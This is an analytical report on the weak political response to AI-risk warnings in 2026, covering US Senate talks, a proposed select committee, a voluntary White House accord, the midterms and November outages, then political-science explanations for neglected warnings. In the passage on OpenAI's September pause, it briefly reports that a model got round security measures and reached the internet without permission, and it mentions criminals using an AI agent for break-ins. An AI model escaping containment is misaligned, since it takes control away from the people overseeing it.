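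Members of both parties on the Senate Commerce Committee were negotiating a bill that they hoped to advance that week. OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the talks. Anthropic, many Democrats and AI safety groups were sceptical, and critics warned that the law might let the industry police itself. Although the companies publicly agreed that somebody should regulate them, they disagreed about how, so a legislator who wanted to follow their advice would have had to choose between them.

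The longest dispute was about committees. Congress divides its work by subject among standing committees, and AI falls under many of them. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee, which Congress sets up for one purpose, with members from both parties. Lieu had privately suggested the same thing to Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader. Most of Solender's sources thought the idea was popular, but some members disliked it because it might take work from existing committees.

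The anonymous Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong still supported the select committee, saying it would be "a waste" to have staff learn about AI in depth when a panel could "do that work for me". A new committee can therefore attract both members who want more attention to AI and those who would rather leave it to others.

The argument resumed after the election, when Senator John Hickenlooper asked the two candidates for Senate Democratic leader to create a select committee on AI. He complained of "a perception that we haven't done anything" since the Senate's working group of 2023, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. One candidate, Chris Van Hollen, supported the idea. Ron Wyden, who was about to take over the Finance Committee, wanted to see details first, and Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, said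 that taking the subject away from his committee and others "makes no sense". *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that some incoming House chairs lobbied against a panel in their chamber because they wanted to protect their own territory. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Van Hollen on 1 December. Schumer had not said what he thought of the idea.

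This rivalry slows Congress down even when its members take the risk seriously, because a committee chair who wants strict rules for AI may also want to be the one who writes them. Existing committees have experienced staff and could start in January, whereas a new one would have to hire. But the case for a single panel is stronger for loss of control than for most subjects. Committees on finance, labour and energy each have a natural interest in some effect of AI, but none has an obvious duty to ask whether people can keep control of it. The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) recommended a joint panel of both chambers on different grounds, arguing that the threat from automated AI research is serious and urgent enough to warrant decisive action by Congress.

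### Promises and binding results

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It proposed independent evaluators with desks inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of development, and global cooperation (news agency ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, 2026). Anthropic promised to admit evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, and Musk said that Amodei was right.

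Coordination among rivals carried legal risk. Nine days after the essay, news broke of an antitrust lawsuit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow development, possibly harming paying customers (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The claim may well fail, but it gives companies a practical reason to prefer a law, because a company that slows down on a government's orders has a better defence than one that agrees to slow down with its competitors.

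On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's AI company signed a voluntary accord at the White House in place of a law. Under the accord, internal and external auditors would assess the safety of the companies' systems, but nobody outside a company could make it act on what the auditors found. The accord left open the possibility of regulation later, while Trump encouraged the industry to police itself.

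In the UK, the Labour MP Alex Sobel unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence in the same week as Coxon's posts. The drafting must have begun earlier, so the resignation did not prompt the bill. It defines superintelligence as "a system that could disempower state authorities". This definition makes the purpose of the ban clear, but a regulator would have to judge whether a system could do this before anyone had built it. Bills from individual members seldom become law unless ministers give them parliamentary time. Prime Minister Andy Burnham instead called for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI.

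California's SB 53, a binding disclosure law that Governor Newsom signed in 2025, came into force in January 2026. It came before both the intrusion and the resignation, so neither can explain it, but it was one of the few binding laws that already applied to frontier developers when the alarm began.

| Date | Trigger | Promise or proposal | Binding result by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Expert panel's report to California's governor | SB 53: disclosure of safety protocols, reports of incidents | Yes, in force since January 2026 |
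| July 2026 | Intrusion at Hugging Face | "Pacing the Frontier": an international regulator to slow AI | None |
| September 2026 | Coxon's resignation | Kill-switch bill, pause and ban on superintelligence, select committee | None |
| September 2026 | Growing concern in both parties | Senate Commerce Committee's negotiations | None |
| September 2026 | No single event | Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence in the UK | None |
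| 29 September 2026 | Companies' calls for oversight | White House accord: internal and external auditors | None, because the accord is voluntary |
| November 2026 | Scandal over Nvidia and China | Tighter limits on exports of AI chips | Yes, a rule and new trade restrictions |
| 30 November 2026 | No incident, by Amodei's account | Anthropic's delay to training and 14-day wait | None, because the company can change its mind |

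The American government could act quickly on AI when it wanted to. On 29 October the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed a businesswoman close to the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Within 18 days the Commerce Department issued a rule against a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in foreign data centres. A week later it restricted trade with seven companies in South-East Asia. House leaders of both parties also supported adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill. Lau and colleagues do not establish that the scandal caused the rule, which officials may have been preparing already.

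Still, the comparison helps explain why the summer's warnings led to so little action. The chip scandal involved a foreign rival that both parties distrust. The department could already restrict exports, and Congress had several bills to work with. But no federal agency could order OpenAI to stop training a model after the July intrusion, so even an official alarmed by it would first have had to ask Congress for the power.

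### What the midterm elections decided

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. AI was an issue in an estimated 40% of congressional races, according to Bolden's *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Political groups that spent heavily in favour of faster AI development had trouble turning the money into victories, according to Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026).

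These results are weaker evidence of concern about AI risk than campaigners claimed. The exit poll question covered AI and data centres together, so a voter worried about electricity bills gave the same answer as one worried about extinction. Data centres were probably the larger concern. Big majorities opposed having one in their community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), and voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict them. The Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans had all campaigned against data centres, as PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) noted.

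AI did not decide the election either. Voters were unhappy about the economy and the cost of living, and most disapproved of Trump's tariffs and the war with Iran. CBS News (2026) described the vote as a referendum on the president.

An AP-NORC poll in September gives a better indication of what people think about AI risk. 64% of Americans said that AI had developed "too fast", in response to a question that did not mention data centres. The poll does not show what they feared would come of that speed, though. Someone about to lose a job to AI could agree with Coxon about the pace and have no interest in superintelligence.

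Congress responded to the voters' most local complaint, which was about data centres. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permits for construction and protect households from the energy costs of data centres. Opposition to data centres could slow AI development, because companies train their models in them, but the bill does not require safety tests for the models. At least one new member of Congress, William Lawrence of Michigan, had campaigned both against a local data centre and for a pause in AI development.

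### The disruptions of November

In the middle of November a run of technical failures affected American airports, banks and offices. They resembled a focusing event more closely than the July intrusion did, because travellers and bank customers felt the effects immediately. Many people suspected hackers or rogue AI. The organisations gave more ordinary causes, which WSOC-TV's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) and Sunnucks (2026), in *Tech outages spark fears about cyber attacks, machine learning malware*, collected:

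| Date | What failed | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft's email and office services | A hidden defect in a network fix that began in the summer |
| 13 November | US air traffic, for over four hours | Installation of a router in Arkansas |
| 16 November | Payments at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple's online shops and music service | An internal update |
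| 17 November | A classified network at the National Security Agency | Scheduled maintenance |

The Trump administration said there was "zero" sign that the failures were connected or that criminals had caused them. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, told a congressional hearing that he was "98% sure" no foreign power was responsible. Bri Frost, who works for a cybersecurity firm, pointed out that such denials usually come before anyone has finished investigating, and may reduce public trust even if they prove correct.

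Some specialists doubted that the failures were a coincidence. L.A. Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) quoted T.J. Marlin, the head of a technology company, as calling it "statistically improbable" that so many systems would fail by chance in one week. We can't judge that claim without knowing how often large systems fail in a normal week, and after airports have closed, journalists also report failures they would otherwise ignore. Herbert Lin of Stanford University thought a common cause very unlikely but would not rule it out.

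AI may have contributed indirectly to the failures, because AI models now find flaws in software faster than companies can safely repair them, and a hurried repair can break the system it was meant to protect. Senator Mark Warner thought this pressure was playing a role, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed efforts to patch and upgrade old systems. *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Guardian, named decades-old infrastructure as the other underlying cause. Hurried repairs are a plausible explanation for the failures at Microsoft and Apple, which both blamed changes to their own systems, but a weaker one for the air traffic failure, which began with new equipment. None of the organisations said publicly that it had been repairing a flaw found by AI.

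There were real attacks that month too. Hackers breached an unclassified CIA system, and IBTimes UK's *Cyberattacks and Outages in November* (2026) also listed incidents at hospitals and universities, with no sign of a common campaign. The FBI warned in a November bulletin that criminals had been using an AI agent to automate break-ins since August, sometimes gaining high-level access in under three hours. The evidence for this misuse of AI is better than the evidence that AI caused the failures at airports and banks.

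The November failures drew attention mainly to ageing computer systems. *‘What the hell is going on?’* (Geller, 2026), which covered the House hearing, also focused on these systems and warned that businesses would struggle to replace them as AI found more of their flaws. Campaigners for AI regulation could make only limited use of the failures because there was not yet enough evidence to blame rogue AI.

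### Whether attention had faded by December

In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei said Anthropic would delay the main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and make the model act more reliably as intended. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company had moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to making them safer and was moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the lost time.

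Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, described this as a small step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei wanted Congress to require a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days. The difference fits his argument that companies cannot go far alone, because one that waits three months will fall behind rivals that don't. His other proposals for a federal law included risk assessments before each round of training, independent audits, and government power to block a model's training or release.

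A few hours later OpenAI's leaders, Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence and requiring companies to prove their safeguards before passing each threshold. They argued that people may be unable to control a system they cannot understand, even if it tries to do what they want. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* explained that they also wanted common standards, so that companies that take time over safety do not lose out to faster competitors. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September, after one got round security measures and reached the internet without permission, and said it had lost ground because of the pause.

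Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported "no new laws, no real enforcement" eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that audits and assessments are fixed costs, which a large company can spread over one family of models but a small firm with many customised models cannot. Anthropic had sold shares to the public eleven days before the essay, so its commercial interests deserve scrutiny. Congress could meet much of Sacks's objection by applying the rules only to the largest models, but safety advocates also worry about small models, because anyone can download some of them and remove their safeguards.

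The day after the two statements, a House subcommittee held a hearing titled "Innovation at Work: How Artificial Intelligence Is Improving American Lives and Advancing Discovery" (House Science Committee, *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing*, 2026). Committees plan hearings weeks ahead, so this was not a reply to Amodei. But it indicates what the outgoing Republican majority wanted to examine in the autumn of 2026, after the intrusion, the resignation and the election.

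Interest had lasted elsewhere in Congress. More than two dozen House members from both parties had formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, and Moran was one of its three chairs. When an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, the caucus intends to work out what happened, with help from its contacts in industry and the intelligence services, and inform Congress's response. Such help would have been useful in July. But a caucus is an informal group and cannot force a company to answer its questions.

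The bills had also become more specific. Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, which she had sponsored with the Republican Jay Obernolte. The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would make companies disclose their work on recursive self-improvement and submit it to audit. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. The stronger bill might then lose the Republican support it needed to become law.

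Outside Congress, a new group called Irreplaceable began a campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s and with a budget of at least $1 million. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, wanted a pause partly because Congress is slow and would need the time to write a good law. In the Senate, Sanders said that AI development should be treated as a national emergency.

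Attention had not faded by early December, but much of it had moved to other aspects of AI. Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, kept a list of the inquiries that members of Congress had promised. Of the four newest entries on 1 December, two were about the scandal at Nvidia, one was about Google's treatment of schools, and one was about the technology that immigration and security agencies buy. The Democrats' agenda also included AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents, but it was competing with all of these topics.

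The new Congress will meet on 3 January 2027. Senate Democrats will need four Republican votes to end debate on most bills. Trump has said repeatedly that AI needs little regulation, and if he vetoes a bill, its supporters will need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. If every Democrat is in favour and every member votes, they will need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House.

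## Why do governments tend to underweight dangers that experts warn of?

Governments often do little about a danger until it has caused serious harm somewhere, even if experts described it years earlier. In January 2005 specialists called the flood defences of California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb". In 2006, after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, the state's voters approved $3 billion for the levees, as Healy and Malhotra recount in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009).

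Political scientists explain governments' slow response to expert warnings in several ways, including officials' limited attention and the number of warnings they receive. The main studies dealt with floods, budgets, pollution and wars rather than AI, so applying their findings to AI policy is an inference.

### Limited attention

Jones and Baumgartner (2005) argue in *The Politics of Attention* that governments, much like people, have limited attention and must take problems in turn. Many agencies can work on routine business in parallel, but a major change usually needs the president, Congress or the courts, who can deal with only a few subjects at once. While they argue about taxes, the public health system may be deteriorating, and by the time they turn to it, a small correction is no longer enough. Policy therefore tends to stay almost the same for years and then change abruptly.

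Agencies, lobby groups, universities and think tanks send officials in Washington far more information than they can use, so the hard part is deciding what to ignore. Emotion often guides that choice, because officials can tell which constituents are angry even when they cannot compare fifty problems. The choice also depends on what else is happening, so a warning that leads to action in a quiet year may be ignored in a busy one, even if the evidence is the same.

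People also find it hard to weigh one danger against another. Jones and Baumgartner point out that more Americans died on the roads in the month after the attacks of 11 September 2001 than in the attacks themselves. Most people would still recoil at moving money from homeland security to road safety.

According to Jones and Baumgartner, getting a hearing in American government is fairly easy and getting a decision is much harder, so hearings should respond to new information sooner than laws do. AI policy fits this pattern. Congress heard many more witnesses on AI after 2022 but had passed no law on the safety of advanced AI by early December 2026. However, the same could be true if Congress had listened carefully and found the warnings unconvincing. Better evidence of a crowded agenda comes from September 2026, when some House members wanted to legislate on AI with only a few sitting days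 left before the election.

Limited attention can also lead governments to do too much. Jones and Baumgartner argue that officials who have ignored something for years may overreact once they notice it, because they give it too much weight. They cite the invasion of Iraq in 2003, which the Bush administration justified with ambiguous evidence of weapons of mass destruction. If they are right, a government that neglects AI risk now could later pass a hasty and badly designed law.

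### A ready solution and a political opening

The political scientist John Kingdon asked why officials act on a problem in one year and not in another. He thought three things had to come together: a problem that officials recognise, a solution they consider workable, and favourable politics. These develop largely independently. Specialists may refine a proposal for years without any official taking it up, while elections and shifts in public mood happen for unrelated reasons. When all three coincide, a "policy window" opens, but it may soon close.

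On this account, a frightening warning can fail to prompt action simply because it comes without a remedy. Officials tend to treat a danger they cannot reduce as a condition to live with, and spend their time on problems they might solve. The one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI risked being set aside in this way because it proposed no policy.

California Governor Newsom vetoed mandatory safety tests in 2024 and signed the milder SB 53 a year later. The warnings about advanced AI were much the same in both years, so the main change was in the proposed solution, as Kingdon's theory would suggest. However, the theory can fit almost any law after the event, because every law has some problem behind it and some politician willing to sign it. It may be more useful as a checklist for campaigners than as a way to predict which laws will pass.

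### The rise and fall of public interest

Public interest in a problem can fade long before anyone has solved it. Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, described an "issue-attention cycle". At first a problem worries only specialists. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people are confident that society can solve the problem quickly. Next they discover the cost, which includes sacrifices by those who benefit from the problem. Some become discouraged, others get bored, and a newer issue draws their attention. The original problem then enters a prolonged period of little attention, with brief returns of interest, although the agencies and programmes that the government set up at the height of the alarm usually survive.

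Public concern about flooding faded in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina. In late 2006, 30% of residents put repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By the middle of 2008, only 2% named hurricane protection as their top concern, according to polls that Healy and Malhotra cite. The wording explains part of the drop, since it is easier to make the top two than to come first, but it can hardly explain all of it. A similar lapse followed Hurricane Betsy in 1965. The federal government began to improve the city's levees, with completion due in 1978, but the date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was unfinished when Katrina struck in 2005.

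The cycle only partly fits AI. As Downs would have expected, the British and American AI safety institutes lasted beyond the alarm of 2023, although under new names. But public concern did not fade as the cycle predicts. In September 2026 most Americans thought AI had developed too fast, and Congress was more alarmed than in 2023.

One explanation for the continued interest in AI is that the problem kept changing. People tire of smog because it is much the same from year to year, whereas AI companies kept releasing more capable models, and there were new incidents to report in 2026. Downs also expected interest to fade fastest when most people do not suffer from a problem themselves. Most people have not suffered from a loss of control over AI, while those living near a data centre may notice rising electricity bills, so the debate about AI catastrophe may still fade as he described.

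### Why preventing a disaster wins few votes

Elected officials have more reason to prevent disasters if voters reward them for it. Healy and Malhotra tested whether American voters do. They took the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in about 3,100 counties and added up what the federal government had spent on disasters in each county in the three years before each election. They divided the spending into relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control and planning for earthquakes. They then estimated the following equation:

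*vote share of the president's party = county effect + year effect + a × damage + b × relief + c × preparedness + d × the party's previous vote share*

The county effect removes whatever stays constant about a place, such as its usual politics or exposure to hurricanes, and the year effect removes whatever happened to the whole country, such as a recession. The coefficients *b* and *c* then show whether the president's party did better than usual in a county that had received more money than usual. Relief and preparedness enter as the logarithm of spending per person plus one dollar, so a few counties with very large payments do not dominate the result.

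Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending (*b* = 0.454, statistically significant) but showed no clear response to preparedness spending (*c* = −0.136, statistically indistinguishable from zero). If relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party would gain 0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2), or about 0.77 percentage points. Nationally, that is roughly $27,000 of relief for each additional vote.

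Yet Healy and Malhotra, who compared the damage in each county with earlier spending there, estimated that $1 of preparedness prevented about $7 of damage in a single four-year election cycle. The figure rose to about $15 over the longer run, assuming an interest rate of 4% a year and defences that lose 6% of their effectiveness annually. From 1985 to 2004, natural disasters did an average of $16.5 billion of damage a year. The federal government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, about a sixteenth as much.

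The $15 is an average, and a government that had already paid for its most urgent projects would get less from the next one. The research was observational, so other changes within a county could account for some of the link between relief and votes. But *c* stayed close to zero when Healy and Malhotra added controls for income, race and total federal spending.

Their results count against some popular explanations for this behavior. Spending in the year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years, so voters had not simply forgotten the early part of the term. Projects that began and ended under one president won no votes, so voters were probably not just unsure whom to thank. Large projects did no better than small ones. Voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals but not relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris. Healy and Malhotra could not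 tell whether voters would also reward preparedness spending that went to individuals, because only 0.4% of it did.

In surveys, Americans living in fire-prone parts of northern California or on hurricane coasts were no more willing than others to support spending on preparedness. Support may be higher when people can see the results. After 11 September 2001 the government spent heavily on airport security, which every passenger can see. In the late 1990s a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities up to $1 million each to prepare for disasters and involved local businesses and leaders in the work. Relative to the previous election, the Democrats, who held the presidency, did about 1.9 percentage points better in the counties involved than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because the communities may have differed in other ways.

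Politicians can probably expect little reward for reducing AI risk. Work to prevent loss of control over AI benefits everybody a little, pays nobody directly and, if it succeeds, leaves voters with no visible result. In November 2026 the Senate advanced its bill on the energy costs of data centres, while supporters of a federal law on the safety of advanced AI were still arguing over drafts. Politicians who want to give voters something they will notice would be expected to act in that order, but so would senators who simply found data centres easier to agree on.

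A government that neglects its levees can still pay for repairs after a flood, and voters will even thank it. But in the worst AI scenarios, where people permanently lose control of advanced AI, there might be no government left to send relief.

### Short terms of office

Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, and a safety measure would halve that to 0.5%. The chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* years is 1 − 0.99ⁿ without the measure and 1 − 0.995ⁿ with it. Over 30 years, the measure cuts the chance from about 26% to 14%. Over a four-year term, it cuts the chance from about 3.9% to 2.0%, so an official who considers only that term sees about a sixth of the 30-year benefit. The table shows the same calculation for other American terms of office.

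| Period the official counts | Chance without the measure | Chance with the measure | Share of the 30-year benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years (House of Representatives) | 2.0% | 1.0% | 8% |
| 4 years (president) | 3.9% | 2.0% | 16% |
| 6 years (Senate) | 5.9% | 3.0% | 24% |
| 30 years | 26.0% | 14.0% | 100% |

Suppose the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and the measure costs $50 billion, all paid now. Ignoring interest, the measure prevents an expected $121 billion in losses over 30 years, well above its cost. Within the four-year term it prevents only $20 billion in expected losses, so the same official would reject it.

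Delay makes the calculation worse. If the measure takes two years to come into force, the benefit within a four-year term halves to about one percentage point, while the benefit over 30 years falls only from 12 points to 11. At least one federal measure on AI has taken nearly two years.

These numbers are invented, and few officials have interests as narrow as those of the official in the example. Many hope for re-election or care about their party's reputation, and most have children. Healy and Malhotra's results don't confirm the mechanism either, since they found that voters ignore prevention even when the whole project fits within one presidency. A politician with a thirty-year term might still choose disaster relief over levees if voters kept rewarding relief.

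Short terms of office explain inaction on AI less well than they did ten years ago. In 2016 the White House thought general AI was decades away, so a president could expect to leave office long before it mattered. Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026 was about the end of the decade. A senator elected to a six-year term that November will serve until January 2033, and would still be in office if a catastrophe came on that schedule. A senator who does nothing today probably doubts the forecast, or doubts that the proposed law would help.

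### Divided responsibility and missing expertise

Some dangers do not fit the way a government divides its work. Each department sees the part that concerns it and may assume that another is dealing with the rest. Even when several departments agree that something must be done, any one of them can hold up a joint plan.

Divided responsibility can also help a government notice a danger. Jones and Baumgartner found in earlier research that congressional committees with overlapping subjects together gather more information, because no single committee can control what Congress hears. People whom one committee ignores can take their case to another. In the 1950s American officials saw nuclear power mainly as scientific progress, but by the 1960s the debate also covered pollution, workers' safety and the spread of weapons. A government with a single nuclear authority, staffed by enthusiasts for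 the technology, might have taken longer to consider these dangers.

Overlapping responsibility therefore tends to slow action more than it hides problems. The greater worry is a danger that nobody is responsible for. Loss of control of AI may be one, which is part of the case for a select committee in Congress. Giving one body clear responsibility might lead to more action, but that is only an inference, since an agency can be responsible for a subject and still assign it too few staff.

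Officials also need staff who can judge whether a technical warning is sound. Without them, an official must rely on the person giving the warning or on the company it concerns, and both have interests of their own. Waiting can then look responsible, because the official has no independent reason to believe either of them.

Governments may lack this expertise partly by choice. In *The Politics of Information*, Baumgartner and Jones describe a "paradox of search" in which the harder a government looks for problems, the more it finds, and each one could lead to a new programme. A legislator who wants a smaller government therefore has a reason to employ fewer analysts. In 1995 Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on science and technology since the 1970s.

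The UK's experience suggests that technical expertise in government does not by itself lead to legislation. Its AI Security Institute has examined advanced models since 2023, yet in September 2026 the prime minister called for a global pact rather than a British ban on superintelligence. Technical staff may have improved the advice that ministers received, but ministers may also have thought that a law in one country would achieve little, and hiring more evaluators would not change that.

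### Telling true warnings from noise

After a disaster, it is usually easy to find somebody who predicted it. In *Pearl Harbor*, Wohlstetter (1962) asked why the Japanese attack of December 1941 surprised the United States, which could read secret Japanese codes. In passages quoted in a CIA review of the book, she argues that Washington had the relevant information but also "a plethora" of irrelevant information, much of it about the war in Europe. Before the attack, each signal had several possible meanings, and people tend to notice the signals that support what they already expect. American analysts could list British and Dutch territories that Japan might attack on 30 November or 7 December, but they still did not expect a strike on Hawaii. The relevant information was also scattered among different agencies.

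An example with invented numbers shows how hard it can be to sort true warnings from false ones. Suppose a ministry receives 1,000 warnings of disaster in a year, of which 10 are true. Its analysts identify 9 of the 10 true warnings and wrongly accept only 5% of the 990 false ones, or about 50. About 85% of the 59 warnings that reach the minister are therefore false. After a few expensive false alarms, the minister may well start to ignore the analysts, even though they are doing excellent work. That would still be a mistake if the disasters are terrible and the precautions cheap, because preventing one disaster would then justify acting on about six false warnings.

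Analysts also have to choose between alerting a decision-maker now and waiting until they know more. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a study that revisits Pearl Harbor, models this choice. The answer depends partly on whether the signals are independent or correlated. Independent signals are stronger evidence, just as ten witnesses who saw a fire from different streets are better evidence than ten people who heard about it from the same neighbour.

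Thousands of people signed the 2023 AI pause letter, but many were reacting to the same few models and had read the same arguments. Likewise, the Anthropic employees who publicly supported Coxon shared an employer with him and probably much of their evidence. Officials should therefore give these warnings more weight than they would give a single expert, but far less than they would give that many independent experts.

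Christoph Meyer of King's College London doubted that leaders usually ignore plentiful, good warnings. He thought people might exaggerate afterwards how clear the warnings were and how easily officials could have known whom to believe (King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?*, 2019). With two colleagues, he compared how three governments and three international organisations received warnings about Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2020), in *Warning about war*, treat a warning as an attempt to persuade. Its success depends on the type of conflict, the political situation, and the relationship between the person giving the warning and its recipient. They think blaming officials' lack of political will is too simple.

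*How to warn* (Meyer and Otto, 2016) also distinguishes signs of trouble from warnings. Troops near a border are a sign, which becomes a warning when somebody tells a minister what the troops are likely to do. The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a sign, and most members of Congress did not react to it, but they did react in September when Coxon told them plainly what he thought was coming. Other things also helped him, such as his timing and the shares he had given up, but the contrast suggests that some apparent official indifference is due to a failure to explain the danger.

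Poor explanation by experts is not the only reason governments underweight dangers. In 2024, 25 researchers set out the risks of AI in *Science* and asked for specific measures, but most governments adopted few of them. Their leaders had received a clear warning from prominent scientists, so there must be other reasons, perhaps that leaders gain little from prevention or that they disagreed with the warning.

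### Neglect of false alarms

Nearly all of these mechanisms would also lead a government to neglect a false alarm. A crowded agenda pushes out bad warnings along with good ones. Voters give no credit for protection against a flood that would not have happened, and an official with two years left in office has little reason to investigate a danger thirty years off, real or imaginary. The lack of a ready solution, the boredom that Downs described and the gaps between departments also hinder action whether or not the experts are right. A campaigner who shows that officials are distracted or have poor incentives therefore still needs separate evidence that AI is dangerous.

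Government neglect of a warning counts in the warning's favour only if governments neglect true warnings more often than false ones. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a warning is true, and believes that governments neglect 90% of warnings whether or not they are true. Learning that the government has neglected this one should leave their estimate at 20%. If governments are somewhat better at spotting real dangers, and neglect 60% of true warnings but 90% of false ones, the estimate should fall to about 14%.

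Famous failures such as Pearl Harbor and Katrina are misleading examples, because people remember ignored warnings mainly when disaster follows. Officials in 1941 also had to read warnings that came to nothing, but histories rarely cover those. Expertise differs from the other mechanisms because capable staff should dismiss false alarms more often than true ones. A government's inaction is therefore stronger evidence of a false alarm when its staff are more capable, provided that they examined the warning and the government listened to them.

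## Is the weak response inattention, or disagreement and competing interests?

The official response to warnings about AI may be weak because officials have not considered the risk, because they have considered it and doubted it, or because they accept it but put other aims first. Any of these would lead to few laws and small budgets, so telling them apart requires other evidence.

| Explanation | What the files would contain | What would change the response |
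|---|---|---|
| Officials have not considered the risk | No assessment, and no sign that anyone raised the subject | A briefing |
| Officials doubt the risk | An assessment with reasons, like the White House report of 2016 | New evidence about AI |
| Officials put other aims first | Statements that accept the danger, next to decisions that favour growth or rivalry with China | A cheaper precaution, or one that also binds rivals |

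The last column gives the better test, because people can come up with reasons for inaction afterwards. A minister who calls the evidence weak, and says exactly the same when stronger evidence arrives, probably had another reason for not acting. The explanations can also combine. It is easier to doubt a danger that would be expensive to address, and an official who has settled on doubt has little reason to read the next warning.

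### The case for doubt

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case for doubt in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to matter a great deal, and they count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too. But they reject treating AI as a separate species that may soon become superintelligent.

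Their first argument is that society should have years to notice problems and respond, because AI takes time to develop and spread. *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by Narayanan for the World Bank, separates this process into three stages, each of which takes time: inventing a method, such as a language model; building products that use it, such as an AI code editor; and the slow process by which people adopt those products and reorganise their work around them.

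The second argument is that a company will not let an AI system run anything important until the system has proved reliable in less important work. A system that followed its instructions in absurdly literal ways would fail at small tasks and lose its customers long before anyone gave it power. On this view, a catastrophic loss of control requires a great many people to hand over authority without a trial period, which is not how businesses usually adopt technology.

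Narayanan and Kapoor take misuse more seriously, because a criminal does not have to wait for slow-moving organisations to adopt AI. They want governments to invest in resilience, which means strengthening the many systems an attacker might target. In May 2026 they explained in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* why they prefer this to "extraordinary" intervention. They wrote that a measure is more extraordinary if it restricts people because of harm that has not yet happened, if it falls on people who would not themselves cause the harm, or if it bypasses normal lawmaking, as an emergency declaration does. The more of these features it has, the stronger its justification must be.

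They compare such measures with the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. That effort worked as well as it did because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They think AI has no equivalent bottleneck and that hostile states can match the best models within months. They therefore expect restrictions to take great effort and still fail to fully contain the technology. They object much less to milder steps, and think voluntary tests before a model's release could give defenders time to prepare.

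Kapoor and Narayanan do not give governments a reason to do nothing, however. They complain that governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience, and blame this partly on how slow and rigid the federal government has become. They warn that officials who keep neglecting resilience may be forced into the heavier restrictions later.

They are also wary of reading too much into a single product. When GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025 and interest in their essay surged, they wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that anyone who changed sides because of one release must have had little evidence to begin with. They were equally skeptical in May 2026, after Google said its AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. With three colleagues, they pointed out that the prompt ran to thousands of lines, that Google had released neither the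 code nor the logs, and that students often build simple operating systems as an exercise. They still accepted the experiment as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods almost unaided.

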